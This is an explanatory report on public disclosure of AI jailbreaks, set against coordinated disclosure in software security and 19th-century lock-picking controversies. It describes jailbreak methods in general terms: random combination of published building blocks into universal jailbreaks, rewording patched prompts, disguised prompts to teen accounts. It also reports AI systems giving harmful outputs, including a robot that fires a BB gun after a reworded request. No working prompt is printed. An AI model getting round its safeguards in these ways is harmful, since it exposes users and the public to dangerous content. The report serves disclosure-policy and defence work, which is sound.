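# Showing AI jailbreaks to the public: disclosure norms, evidence and company policies

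## What a jailbreak is and how people show them to the public

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model that gets it to produce material its safeguards should block. This can range from a tasteless joke to sexual images of a real person or instructions for a weapon. People have traded jailbreaks online since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. According to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025), early users mostly wanted ChatGPT to tell jokes it should not have told. Models can do much more now, and jailbreaks have spread from forums to videos and posts, some with more than a million views. It is no longer clear whether showing a jailbreak is a public service or a hazard.

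### Safeguards and the ways around them

A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model. Developers mostly rely on two. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run a classifier alongside it, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which describes much the same pair and warns that neither is foolproof.

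A known weakness of refusal training is that it changes which answers a model gives but leaves most of what the model learned in place. In Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, a researcher explained, "It's not as if you're removing the information about how to build bombs." Some developers now try to remove dangerous knowledge, which they call unlearning, but a model still needs to know a lot of chemistry to help a student with it.

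Jailbreaks differ in how widely they work. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers outsiders money for reporting flaws, defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably produces forbidden answers whatever the question. A narrow jailbreak works only for a particular question or setting. Attackers would much prefer a universal jailbreak because they wouldn't need a new one for each question. Narrow ones can still provoke a strong reaction. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, though it remains hard to score how dangerous any given jailbreak is.

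The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines open-weight models as models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifier or retrain the model until it stops refusing, so a determined user may not need a jailbreak. The maker also cannot update copies already in use, so a jailbreak may keep working on them indefinitely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of open problems in the field, puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

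### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

When somebody finds a bug in ordinary software, the maker can usually locate the faulty lines of code, rewrite them and send out an update that removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. A model's behaviour, including its refusals, comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers to fit examples, so there are no faulty lines to rewrite. A jailbreak is a request that those examples did not prepare the model for. In an early study of how disclosure rules would have to change, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that such flaws are hard to pin down and can be easy to exploit, and that a patch often fixes only part of the problem.

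CSET also judged that working attacks on learned systems were brittle, often failed and were more useful as warnings than as weapons. That judgment is now outdated. In July 2026 Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for the safety non-profit FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, nearly all from published papers, code repositories and social media, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose the combinations. Good safeguards evidently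 make a large difference, but where they are weak, an attacker can find a universal jailbreak using public material and a few hundred dollars.

A jailbreak written for one company's model can also work on a rival's, because the models learn from similar text by similar methods and tend to share weaknesses. An ordinary software bug normally affects only one company's program unless a rival uses the same code. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the security firm Mindgard found that a simple prompt that had drawn graphic sexual and violent images from ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, and Mindgard replied that enough attempts would eventually succeed. Timm and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which companies patch the exact wording of a prompt once it circulates widely, but the idea behind it still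 works after somebody rewrites it.

Repeating a jailbreak takes no programming, only typing or talking. In December 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests of ChatGPT accounts it had registered as belonging to teenagers. The share of harmful responses rose to 82% when the testers disguised their risky prompts, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The testers were professionals who knew what to try, so the figure does not measure what teenagers do. But it does suggest that someone who has learned such a trick can easily get harmful responses from an account registered to a 13-year-old.

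### How much to show, and to whom

Arguments about publishing jailbreaks tend to run two choices together: how much to reveal, and who gets to see it.

The least anyone can reveal about a jailbreak is that a flaw exists. In December 2025, the UK government announced that its AI Security Institute had found some way to bypass every system it tested, which tells an attacker almost nothing. Showing the result reveals more. Axios described images that Grok produced but withheld the prompt, which it had reviewed. A publisher can also name the kind of technique, as Timm and colleagues do when they sort their building blocks into families. The fullest disclosure is the working prompt itself.

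A result-only demonstration proves that a safeguard failed, while a reproducible demonstration also gives viewers enough information to repeat the jailbreak. The boundary is hard to write into a rule because it depends on the viewer. A clip that is result-only for a casual viewer may be enough for a specialist to reproduce the jailbreak. Most people learn nothing useful from the name of a technique, but Timm and colleagues treated public descriptions as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks" and built their own versions from them.

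The narrowest audience for a jailbreak is the company that made the model. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal the flaws they find, even those Anthropic has already fixed. A wider audience includes specialists, such as other researchers, rival companies and government testers. The widest is the general public, who may see it on social media.

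Any level of detail can go to any audience, and a single finding can be released in two versions. The FAR.AI team published shortened transcripts with the jailbreaks removed and sent the unredacted ones privately to the companies concerned. A result alone can reach a very broad public. For example, *Government Investigators Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Generate Detailed Terrorist Attack* (Charles, 2026) reported an official finding about attack plans on BroBible, a sports and entertainment site. Few people object to this kind of disclosure. The disagreement is mostly about posting working prompts publicly, because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, bad actors could use a powerful jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer patches it.

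### What audiences have seen so far

A vivid example is a video from the YouTube channel InsideAI that circulated in December 2025. The presenter, Jason Howell, talks to Max, a humanoid robot that holds a BB gun and takes instructions from ChatGPT. The robot appears to be a Unitree G1, which costs about £21,000, according to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*. Howell asks Max to shoot him, and Max refuses, even when he threatens to shut down all AI permanently. When Howell rewords the request, the robot raises the gun and fires a pellet into his chest. He is startled but unhurt. The video had more than a million YouTube views by 21 December, according to *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* (Lam, 2025).

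It is unclear how much of this happened as shown. PC Gamer reported that a human helped to send the commands but did not interfere with the AI's instructions. In *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation*, Buckley relayed viewers' complaint that the host and robot never appear in the same frame, so somebody off camera could have fired the gun. RoboHorizon's unsigned article *AI 'Jailbreak' Hype Masks Real Robot Threat* (2025) said the scene was staged, with a person piloting the robot by remote control, but offered no evidence. The gunshot proves very little, though the conversation is believable because its trick is nearly as old as chatbots.

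Viewers could have repeated the conversation, since the video plays the whole exchange and PC Gamer printed it word for word. But without a robot, they would only get a chatbot that agrees to play a part, and they would learn nothing dangerous. The jailbreak was reproducible and more or less harmless, though the images in the video were alarming.

Mindgard's July 2026 finding about Grok was more troubling, but readers could not repeat it from the coverage. Mindgard did record a video of the jailbreak working and gave it to Axios as evidence.

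YouTube also has tutorials whose titles promise a working jailbreak method. Two for 2026 models have roughly 20,000 and 56,000 views, and an older one has about 760,000. The makers intend viewers to copy the method, but many of these videos probably don't stay useful for long because companies patch well-known prompts.

Many popular clips look like jailbreaks but aren't. ZME Science described a viral TikTok video in which an engineer gives spoken orders to a rifle on a robotic arm, with ChatGPT relaying them and the gun firing blanks. The engineer had built the machine to follow his orders, and copying the demonstration would require building another. The Daily Dot covered TikTok clips in which people make ChatGPT's voice break down into gibberish, the most popular with 3.5 million views. Anyone could try this, but it didn't bypass a safeguard. The highest reported view count came from an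 autumn 2026 trend in which people told ChatGPT they were about to delete the app and posted its farewell. One repost on X passed 14 million views, according to The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026).

These few cases are not a systematic sample, but among them the clips with the biggest audiences were harmless, and those meant to teach a method had far fewer viewers. View counts for "AI gone wrong" videos are therefore a poor guide to how many people have learned a usable jailbreak.

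### What a mass audience changes

People seek out security papers and conference talks, but a video feed uses software to choose what to show people who asked for nothing in particular. TikTok does this even before it knows anything about a user. The video-editing company Kapwing reported in June 2026 that 59% of the videos shown to a brand-new account were "AI slop", cheap machine-made filler, according to Tom's Guide's *TikTok’s AI slop problem is spiraling out of control*. Kapwing was not counting jailbreaks, but the same software would show people a jailbreak clip if enough viewers watched it to the end.

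Some of those viewers are children. Tom's Guide reported that child accounts, like new ones, are shown especially large amounts of the filler. X and the chatbot Grok have the same owner. When Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, assessed Grok in January 2026, its head of AI assessments complained that the chatbot's Kids Mode did not work and that "everything can be instantly shared to millions of users on X".

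Viewers also copy what they see. The farewell craze became popular after one creator, Alexandra Cross, posted her own video, and people could join in by typing a sentence and taking a screenshot. A one-sentence jailbreak would be just as easy to pass on. A conference talk on the same flaw is harder to copy because audience members have to follow the argument and usually rebuild the attack themselves.

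Researchers and video makers also have different financial incentives. A researcher who reports a flaw privately may earn a bounty, up to $35,000 in Anthropic's programme, but then has to keep quiet about the flaw. A video maker earns money from attention. The description of another InsideAI video, which Video Highlight reproduces, lists "Jailbroken AI" among the models used and offers viewers a deal from the sponsor, NordVPN. This isn't improper, and sponsorship may pay for informative work, but it also gives video makers a reason to dramatise a finding and to publish it without waiting for a fix.

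Finally, a popular post is hard to take back. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb reported that within hours the forum's members were filling up servers on the chat service Discord, and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete them. Platforms' rules can slow this spread but not undo it. If InsideAI took down its video, the exchange with the robot would still be available in a games magazine.

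A person who finds a way around a model's safeguards has to decide whether to show it to a mass audience and, if so, how much of it to show, how long to wait after telling the maker, and which kinds of harm to show it for.

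## How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

People who find flaws in ordinary software have argued since the 1980s about how much to publish and how soon. Most have settled on coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. AI has recently reopened the argument.

### Private reports and the revolt against them

At first, researchers who found a flaw usually told only the company that made the program and hoped it would fix the problem. In 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, began to act as a clearinghouse for these reports. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier (2001), CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the maker and published the details once a fix was ready.

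CERT would not publish a flaw until there was a fix, so a maker could ignore the flaw without fear that CERT would expose it. According to Schneier, some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public, or smeared people who had announced only that a flaw existed. Many flaws went unfixed for years.

Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, gave frustrated researchers another place to report flaws. They posted all the details, sometimes including an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, believed that a maker would fix a flaw faster once customers and journalists could read about it. Attackers could read the list too, but supporters answered that attackers often knew about a flaw months or years before its maker did, so secrecy mostly kept victims from learning about it.

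In 2000 a researcher who went by the name Rain Forest Puppy published a disclosure policy that others could adopt. It gave a software maker five working days to answer a private report of a flaw. The researcher would generally hold off on publishing if the maker answered and kept in touch, but could make the flaw public if the maker didn't respond.

### "Information anarchy"

The dispute peaked in 2001, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had done billions of dollars of damage worldwide. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001) accused the security community of giving the people who wrote the worms the means to do so. Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, so he had a stake in the dispute, but he also had evidence. All five worms he listed exploited flaws for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and some even reused the published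 code and its file names.

Culp also answered the usual arguments for full disclosure. He wrote that administrators needed a patch and could install one without instructions for the attack, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches that makers released before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. He added that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, makers would become less open.

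Large companies liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else criticized it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Culp had compared publishing exploits to yelling "fire" in a crowded cinema. Elias Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq, replied that Culp had "entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". Another researcher used Culp's insult in the title of NMRC's *A Step Towards Information Anarchy*, but the proposal was quite mild. Researchers would tell the software's maker first and allow perhaps five days for an answer and 30 for a fix.

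Schneier gave the most careful reply. He asked readers to imagine a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes an easy tool for exploiting it, and falls after a patch is released, though never to zero because many people don't install patches. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure, which everyone wanted to be small. People who keep a flaw secret are trying to keep the curve low, while those who disclose it accept a higher peak in the hope that the danger will end sooner. Schneier thought the previous eight years or so had shown that disclosure was the better choice.

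He also explained why researchers published so much detail. If they described a flaw vaguely, the maker could deny that it existed, and if they explained the science without giving working code, the maker could call it theoretical. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the finding as theoretical, and customers couldn't tell who was right. A jailbreak demonstration that shows only the result has the same weakness, although a researcher can address it by letting a journalist or another outsider check the prompt, as Mindgard did with Axios.

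Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their tone suggests. Once a patch existed, Culp was happy for researchers to publish which products a flaw affected, how much damage it could do and how to protect against it. Schneier wanted researchers to give software makers a few weeks' notice, and he thought it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to hand out easy attack tools. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. They still disagreed about demonstration code and about whether a researcher could publish before the maker was ready.

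The worms support Culp on the first of these, since the people who wrote them plainly copied published work. But the patches already existed, so the damage also depended on people failing to install them. By contrast, when a company fixes a chatbot model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, though people running downloaded copies of an open-weight model may not.

### The bargain and its deadline

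The compromise that grew out of this dispute usually runs as follows:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it.
2. Both keep it from the public during an embargo, though the researcher may warn other affected companies in private.
3. The researcher sets or agrees a deadline for publication, typically 90 days away.
4. The maker writes a fix and gets it to users.
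5. The researcher publishes the flaw, and the maker gives credit and often some money.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, researchers get credit and payment in exchange for observing the embargo. The public eventually gets the details, which it often didn't under the old secrecy.

For years Microsoft used the term "responsible disclosure" for reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker before publishing it. Researchers disliked the name because it implied that anybody who published without the maker's approval was irresponsible. In 2010 Microsoft switched to "coordinated disclosure". The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, gave software makers common guidance on receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders and publishing advisories.

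The new name and the standard both left open who would set the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's security researchers had let the maker decide for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, therefore gave every maker 90 days and then published whether or not the flaw had been fixed.

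The deadline gives the researcher leverage because the maker has a reason to hurry while the details stay private. Publishing at once gives up that leverage and exposes users the same day. Promising to wait for a fix also gives it up, which was the problem with the early CERT. Makers have to believe the threat, and Project Zero has been strict enough to be believed, making only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, which got 216 days.

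Google (2015) called its 90-day deadline a middle-of-the-road choice when it extended the rule to the whole company. CERT allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90 and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them, 120. The Zero Day Initiative had until recently allowed 180, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. At about the same time, Microsoft (2015) was still urging researchers and companies to "come together and not stand divided". Google made a small concession by adding a 14-day grace period for software makers that had already scheduled a patch.

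Project Zero then spent several years adjusting when it published the details of a flaw that had been fixed. At first it published as soon as a patch came out. In 2020 it tried holding everything until day 90, hoping that makers would patch early to give their users more time to install. Makers didn't speed up much, according to Willis (2021), and still complained that the details came out too soon. So the team moved to a "90+30" rule, which gave makers 90 days to write a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 to install it before the details appeared. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had seven days instead of 90. Tim Willis, who announced the change, expected to shorten the standard deadline soon, perhaps to 84 days in 2022, but it was still 90 in 2025.

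In July 2025 the team began a trial in which, about a week after each report, it announces which maker received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline falls. The trial is meant to help companies that build on other companies' parts, such as a phone maker that may not know its chip supplier has a fix waiting (Willis, 2025). Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A comparable notice for AI would name the model that somebody had jailbroken but leave out the prompt and the answers.

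One of Project Zero's arguments applies poorly to jailbreaks. The team maintains that occasionally publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm, because the flaw is usually only one of several that an attack requires. Finding and combining the rest takes skill and a lot of work, and an attacker capable of that could probably have managed without the report. A working jailbreak prompt, however, is often the whole attack, and using it takes no skill. Google's experience is good evidence that deadlines get companies to act, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to publish a ready-to-use attack when a company misses its deadline.

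### When companies buy silence

Bug bounties gave researchers and companies more reason to coordinate, since researchers got paid for work they had often done for nothing and companies heard about flaws early. But many bounties came with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented how the spread of these agreements is weakening the norms of coordinated disclosure.

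An NDA without an end date removes the company's deadline for fixing the flaw, because a researcher who has accepted it can no longer threaten to publish. This effectively brings back the early CERT system, with a possible payment added. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped to establish coordinated disclosure, has asked why researchers would accept such terms to point out a company's faults to it, perhaps for no pay. A short embargo gives a company time to fix a flaw, but once the fix has reached users, a permanent one seems to add nothing beyond sparing the company embarrassment.

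AI companies have copied these contracts for jailbreaks, though Anthropic has loosened one set of confidentiality rules for software flaws. Its Project Glasswing gives selected partners a model called Mythos to search for these flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic began letting those partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

### A researcher walks away

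In spring 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published six unpatched flaws in Microsoft Windows within about a month, each with demonstration code. Security people call such flaws zero-days, because the maker has had no days to fix them. The six included flaws in the built-in antivirus program Defender and the disk encryption tool BitLocker. Microsoft complained in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that nobody had given it the details before publication.

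The researcher, Nightmare Eclipse, gave a different account in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026), writing that Microsoft had refused to communicate, had been insulting and had deleted the account used to report bugs to it. The researcher also claims to be a former Microsoft employee. Microsoft did not answer questions about that claim, according to Krebs on Security's *A record breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026). The company maintains that it accepts reports from anyone, whatever has happened before. Outsiders cannot tell who acted in bad faith first without seeing the correspondence.

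Microsoft made things worse for itself by raising the prospect of legal action. After an outcry, it said it did not intend to pursue researchers but would report people who broke the law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the affair as an example of what happens when companies make legal threats or go back on their commitments. If the researcher's account is true, broken commitments may have led to the release of the six flaws. The legal threat can't have caused it, because the flaws were already public by then.

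It may have helped prolong the dispute. On 9 June Microsoft released patches that appear to fix at least two of the six flaws. Within hours the researcher published a seventh, according to Constantin's *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (2026). The code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab had already blocked the researcher's accounts, but that didn't stop the releases either. Another Windows flaw followed in November, according to Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026).

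Both sides of the 2001 argument can cite this episode. Microsoft patched some of the flaws within weeks, faster than a 90-day embargo would have required. But Paganini (2026) reported in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It* that attackers began using three of the six. According to a list of the flaws in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*, Microsoft credited one of those three to two other researchers, so Nightmare Eclipse was probably not the only person who knew about it.

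In a smaller, clearer case from the same weeks, another researcher published instructions for exploiting a flaw in Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft program for writing software, and Microsoft had to rush out a temporary fix. Krebs on Security reported that the researcher had not told Microsoft first because the company had silently patched an earlier reported flaw without giving any credit. Giving credit is easy for a company, and withholding it evidently drives away researchers who were willing to cooperate.

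### When AI finds the flaws

The 90-day deadline dates from when skilled people found flaws slowly. Microsoft's June 2026 update fixed nearly 200 flaws, a record for its monthly release, and a single Chrome update that month fixed 429. Microsoft attributes the growing numbers partly to AI tools, which its engineers and outside researchers now use to look for bugs.

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, are clearly a long way behind in patching the flaws that Anthropic reports to them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in this software, whose code anyone can read. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including more than 3,000 sent without that outside check. It knew of patches for 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight. That share will rise,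 because some of the reports were only days old.

AI therefore creates reasons both to lengthen the deadline and to shorten it. Maintainers with hundreds of reports to work through need more time. But if one model can find a flaw, so can another, which an attacker may be using, so each extra week of secrecy protects users less. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that 90 days is long enough for a company to release a new frontier model and for someone to use it to search the same code.

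Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts its standard disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The company said that models can now help write fixes and that it increasingly sees different finders discover the same flaw. It published no figures for the second claim, although the case for a shorter deadline rests largely on it.

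OpenAI had much the same expectation but responded by leaving its timelines open. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it predicted that its models would find more bugs and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with those in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), both of which cover flaws that the companies find in other people's software.

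| | Anthropic (reports from 1 January 2027) | OpenAI (policy of September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | None; OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent |
| Extra time | 14 days if the maker is making progress and asks | Open-ended |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | OpenAI may publish without consent |
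| Maker does not answer | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline | OpenAI may publish or tell a coordinating body |
| Full technical details | Normally 30 days after a patch | No set time |

OpenAI's policy is easier on an overworked volunteer, but it gives up much of the leverage that Google's researchers fought for. OpenAI may publish if a maker has not acted "with appropriate diligence", but it decides this case by case, so the maker can't know when OpenAI will publish and may reasonably guess that it never will.

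Anthropic has not always enforced its disclosure deadlines. It still has not published serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, even though its old deadline has passed, and it is now giving those maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that the deadline these flaws have already passed was three times as long as the new one. The new policy also allows delays. Anthropic generally lets the maintainer decide how severe a flaw is, and a lower rating brings 15 more days. It will also negotiate longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines exclude findings that no human has reviewed, a category that will presumably grow.

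Anthropic also publishes a hash for each finding to show that it holds a flaw without describing it. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text of the report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but when Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can run the same calculation and confirm that they match. A researcher could do the same with a jailbreak prompt to prove later what they had and when. The hash wouldn't show that the prompt works, so someone trustworthy would still have to test it.

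## What happened when lock flaws were made public

About 140 years before Bugtraq started, lock makers and their critics had much the same argument in front of the general public. Enough time has passed for historians to study what burglars did with the information about lock flaws.

### Hobbs and the locks nobody could pick

In the first half of the 19th century, two British firms, Bramah and Chubb, sold locks that most people believed nobody could pick. Bramah kept one in its London shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool that opened it. Only one person had tried, in 1817, and he failed after a week. A convicted housebreaker had spent several weeks trying to pick Chubb's "detector" lock and also failed. The Times wrote that Britons had thought the two makes "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar" (quoted in the magazine Cabinet, 2006).

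Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 as the representative of an American lock maker, and he opened both the Chubb lock and the Bramah lock. According to *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), he first picked the Chubb lock in private, then again before an audience within half an hour. The Bramah lock took him 51 hours, spread over 16 days.

Both firms contested their defeat. Chubb suspected that Hobbs had gained access to its lock beforehand, and was still writing to the press about the affair in 1890. Bramah complained that Hobbs had spent more than two weeks alone with its lock, under conditions that "could only be afforded to an experimentalist". This was a fair point, since a burglar would not have that much time, and several observers agreed that the Bramah was still safe in practice.

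Newspapers differed over how much of the method to print. The Illustrated London News explained it carefully and published drawings of the tools. Other journalists left it out for fear of teaching burglars. The Times worried that the fashion for lock-picking would spread to people in whom skill at it was "not at all to be desired". The fashion did spread to the public. When Bramah put an improved lock in its window as a new challenge to Hobbs, so many passers-by asked to try it that the firm apparently had to take it away.

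Hobbs answered the worry about burglars in his 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, written with George Dodd and edited by Charles Tomlinson. They acknowledged that "many well-meaning persons" thought it wrong to discuss the weaknesses of locks so openly, but called this a fallacy because rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". They added that honest people needed to know if a lock was weak, since thieves would use the weakness anyway. Defenders of full disclosure still quote the passage.

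Hobbs sold locks, so he had an interest in showing that other people's were bad. Hobbs and Dodd printed replies from Bramah and Chubb, but a reviewer of Hobbs's writings thought a partisan book was unavoidable because everyone had by then sided with Bramah, Chubb or Hobbs.

Their claim that rogues already knew is also doubtful for the method Hobbs used. Churchill describes it as apparently new in Britain, where lock experts had for decades considered only older methods, although somebody seems to have tried it on a Bramah lock in 1817. If professional locksmiths didn't know about it, most burglars probably didn't either. The argument that buyers deserve to know is stronger because it doesn't depend on what burglars know.

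### What burglars did next

Burglars seem to have hardly used the method. In 1853 the Wolverhampton Chronicle reported that, despite the publicity, nobody had yet committed a robbery by picking a Chubb lock. The Chronicle was Chubb's local paper, but George Price, a combative safe maker, made "numerous enquiries" and also found no thief who had picked a good modern lock. About ten years later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that thieves had picked the lock in only two. In the most famous theft of the 1850s, thieves who stole gold from a train got past Chubb locks by copying the keys.

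These were private enquiries, not crime statistics, and a thief who picks a lock may leave no sign of it. But newspapers and rival firms were looking for such burglaries and would probably have noticed a wave of them.

The likely explanation is that burglars had easier ways in. One journalist remarked in 1854 that a crowbar forced an expensive lock as easily as a cheap one. Publishing a slow and difficult attack does little harm when criminals already have a quick one. The Victorian record is therefore reassuring about jailbreaks that give people something they could easily get elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks that provide something otherwise very hard to get.

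Publicity changed what lock makers produced. Leading firms brought out improved locks. Patent applications for locks rose in the 1850s, and several were for designs meant to defeat Hobbs's method. A new patent law in 1852 also encouraged applications, so Hobbs was not responsible for the whole rise. Chubb's sales roughly doubled in the ten years after its lock failed. The economy was growing, but Churchill thinks the contests also helped by making old locks look out of date.

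However, lock makers improved resistance to picking, which was what the contests tested. In 1865 burglars broke into a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London, and forced the safe open without touching its lock. Churchill partly blames the contests for making the firms so preoccupied with locks that they neglected the safes around them. AI companies could make the same mistake by fixing whichever jailbreak gets the most views while leaving a less entertaining but more dangerous one unfixed.

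The contests also encouraged makers to treat a single good result as permanent. In 1854 Hobbs spent 24 hours trying and failing to open a lock made by Edwin Cotterill. In 1862 Cotterill was still insisting that it was "rather too late in the history of my locks to dispute their security". Hobbs had argued that makers must keep testing their locks in public against the burglars of the day. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for two AI models in July 2026, and that result should not be treated as permanent either.

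### Trade secrets in 2003 and 2004

Locksmiths continued to keep many weaknesses within the trade. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a short paper on master-keyed locks, the kind in which each tenant's key opens one door and the manager's key opens them all. Using ideas from cryptography, he showed that someone with limited access to such a building could gain much wider access. The paper came out in a technical journal, but after a New York Times reporter wrote about it, locksmiths "freaked out", Blaze recalled. They were more bothered that he had made the flaw public than by the flaw itself.

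The lock trade argued, roughly, that locksmiths needed to know about weaknesses to do their jobs and that everybody else was safer not knowing. This is reasonable when a flaw is expensive to fix, such as one that requires replacing every lock in a large building, because a dishonest tenant could exploit it at once. But a thief can fairly easily learn a secret that a whole trade shares, and some locksmiths had known about this weakness for years while customers who didn't know kept buying the locks.

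Blaze chose a small audience of specialists, but the story reached the general public. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak only in an academic paper likewise can't assume that only specialists will read about it.

In September 2004, cyclists posted videos online showing how easily some of Kryptonite's expensive bicycle locks could be opened with a cheap household object. Both thieves and owners could watch the videos and test the method within minutes. Kryptonite soon offered owners a free exchange. Individual complaints to the company might not have led to a replacement programme so quickly. But owners had to hear about the offer, apply and wait for a new lock, and in the meantime thieves could try the method on any bicycle in the street.

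### Lock-picking for an audience of millions

Lock-picking has since become a popular subject on YouTube. The best-known channel, LockPickingLawyer, has millions of subscribers and shows its presenter opening commercial locks, often in a minute or two. Many hobbyists belong to clubs with two basic rules: pick only locks that you own or have permission to pick, and never pick a lock that is in use, because you could damage a lock that somebody depends on.

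These rules are hard to apply to jailbreaks because anyone who tests a hosted chatbot is working on a company's property while other people are using it. The closest equivalent to picking a padlock that you own and nobody is using is testing an open-weight model on your own computer, although a jailbreak found there may also work on hosted models.

Trevor McNally, a former US marine, makes faster and more mocking videos than LockPickingLawyer. He has more than seven million followers and billions of views, according to Wilkins in *Lock Company Sues Man Who Picked Its Lock, Gets Horribly Humiliated*. In March 2025 Proven Industries, a Florida company, released an advertisement in which a man attacks its $130 trailer lock with a sledgehammer to prove critics wrong. The company suggested on Instagram that McNally only went after cheap locks, according to The Locksmith Journal's *McNallyOfficial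 Sued by Proven Industries For Lock Bypass Video!*. About a month after the advertisement, McNally posted a video in which he watches part of it, swings his legs, sips from a juice box and opens the lock in seconds with a homemade tool.

Proven sued him on 1 May, according to the court docket (PacerMonitor, 2025). Wilkins counted eight claims, including copyright infringement, because McNally had used some of the company's footage, and interference with its business relationships. Since he hadn't spoken in the video, the company also accused him of "defamation by implication". Its lawyers argued that the juice box gave customers the impression that opening the lock was "simple, trivial, and even comical". They asked for an emergency injunction ordering him to take the videos down and stop posting about Proven's locks.

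In *Proven Industries Inc v. McNally* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused the injunction on 25 June. The two-page order gives no reasons itself but refers to those the judge stated at a hearing on 13 June. According to Wilkins, she said at the hearing that losing a repeat customer to criticism was not the kind of interference the law covers. She added, "As long as it's not false, they say what they say." On copyright, The Locksmith Journal reported that she considered McNally's use of the footage transformative, meaning he had turned it into something new, here a mockery of the advertisement. US law often permits such use.

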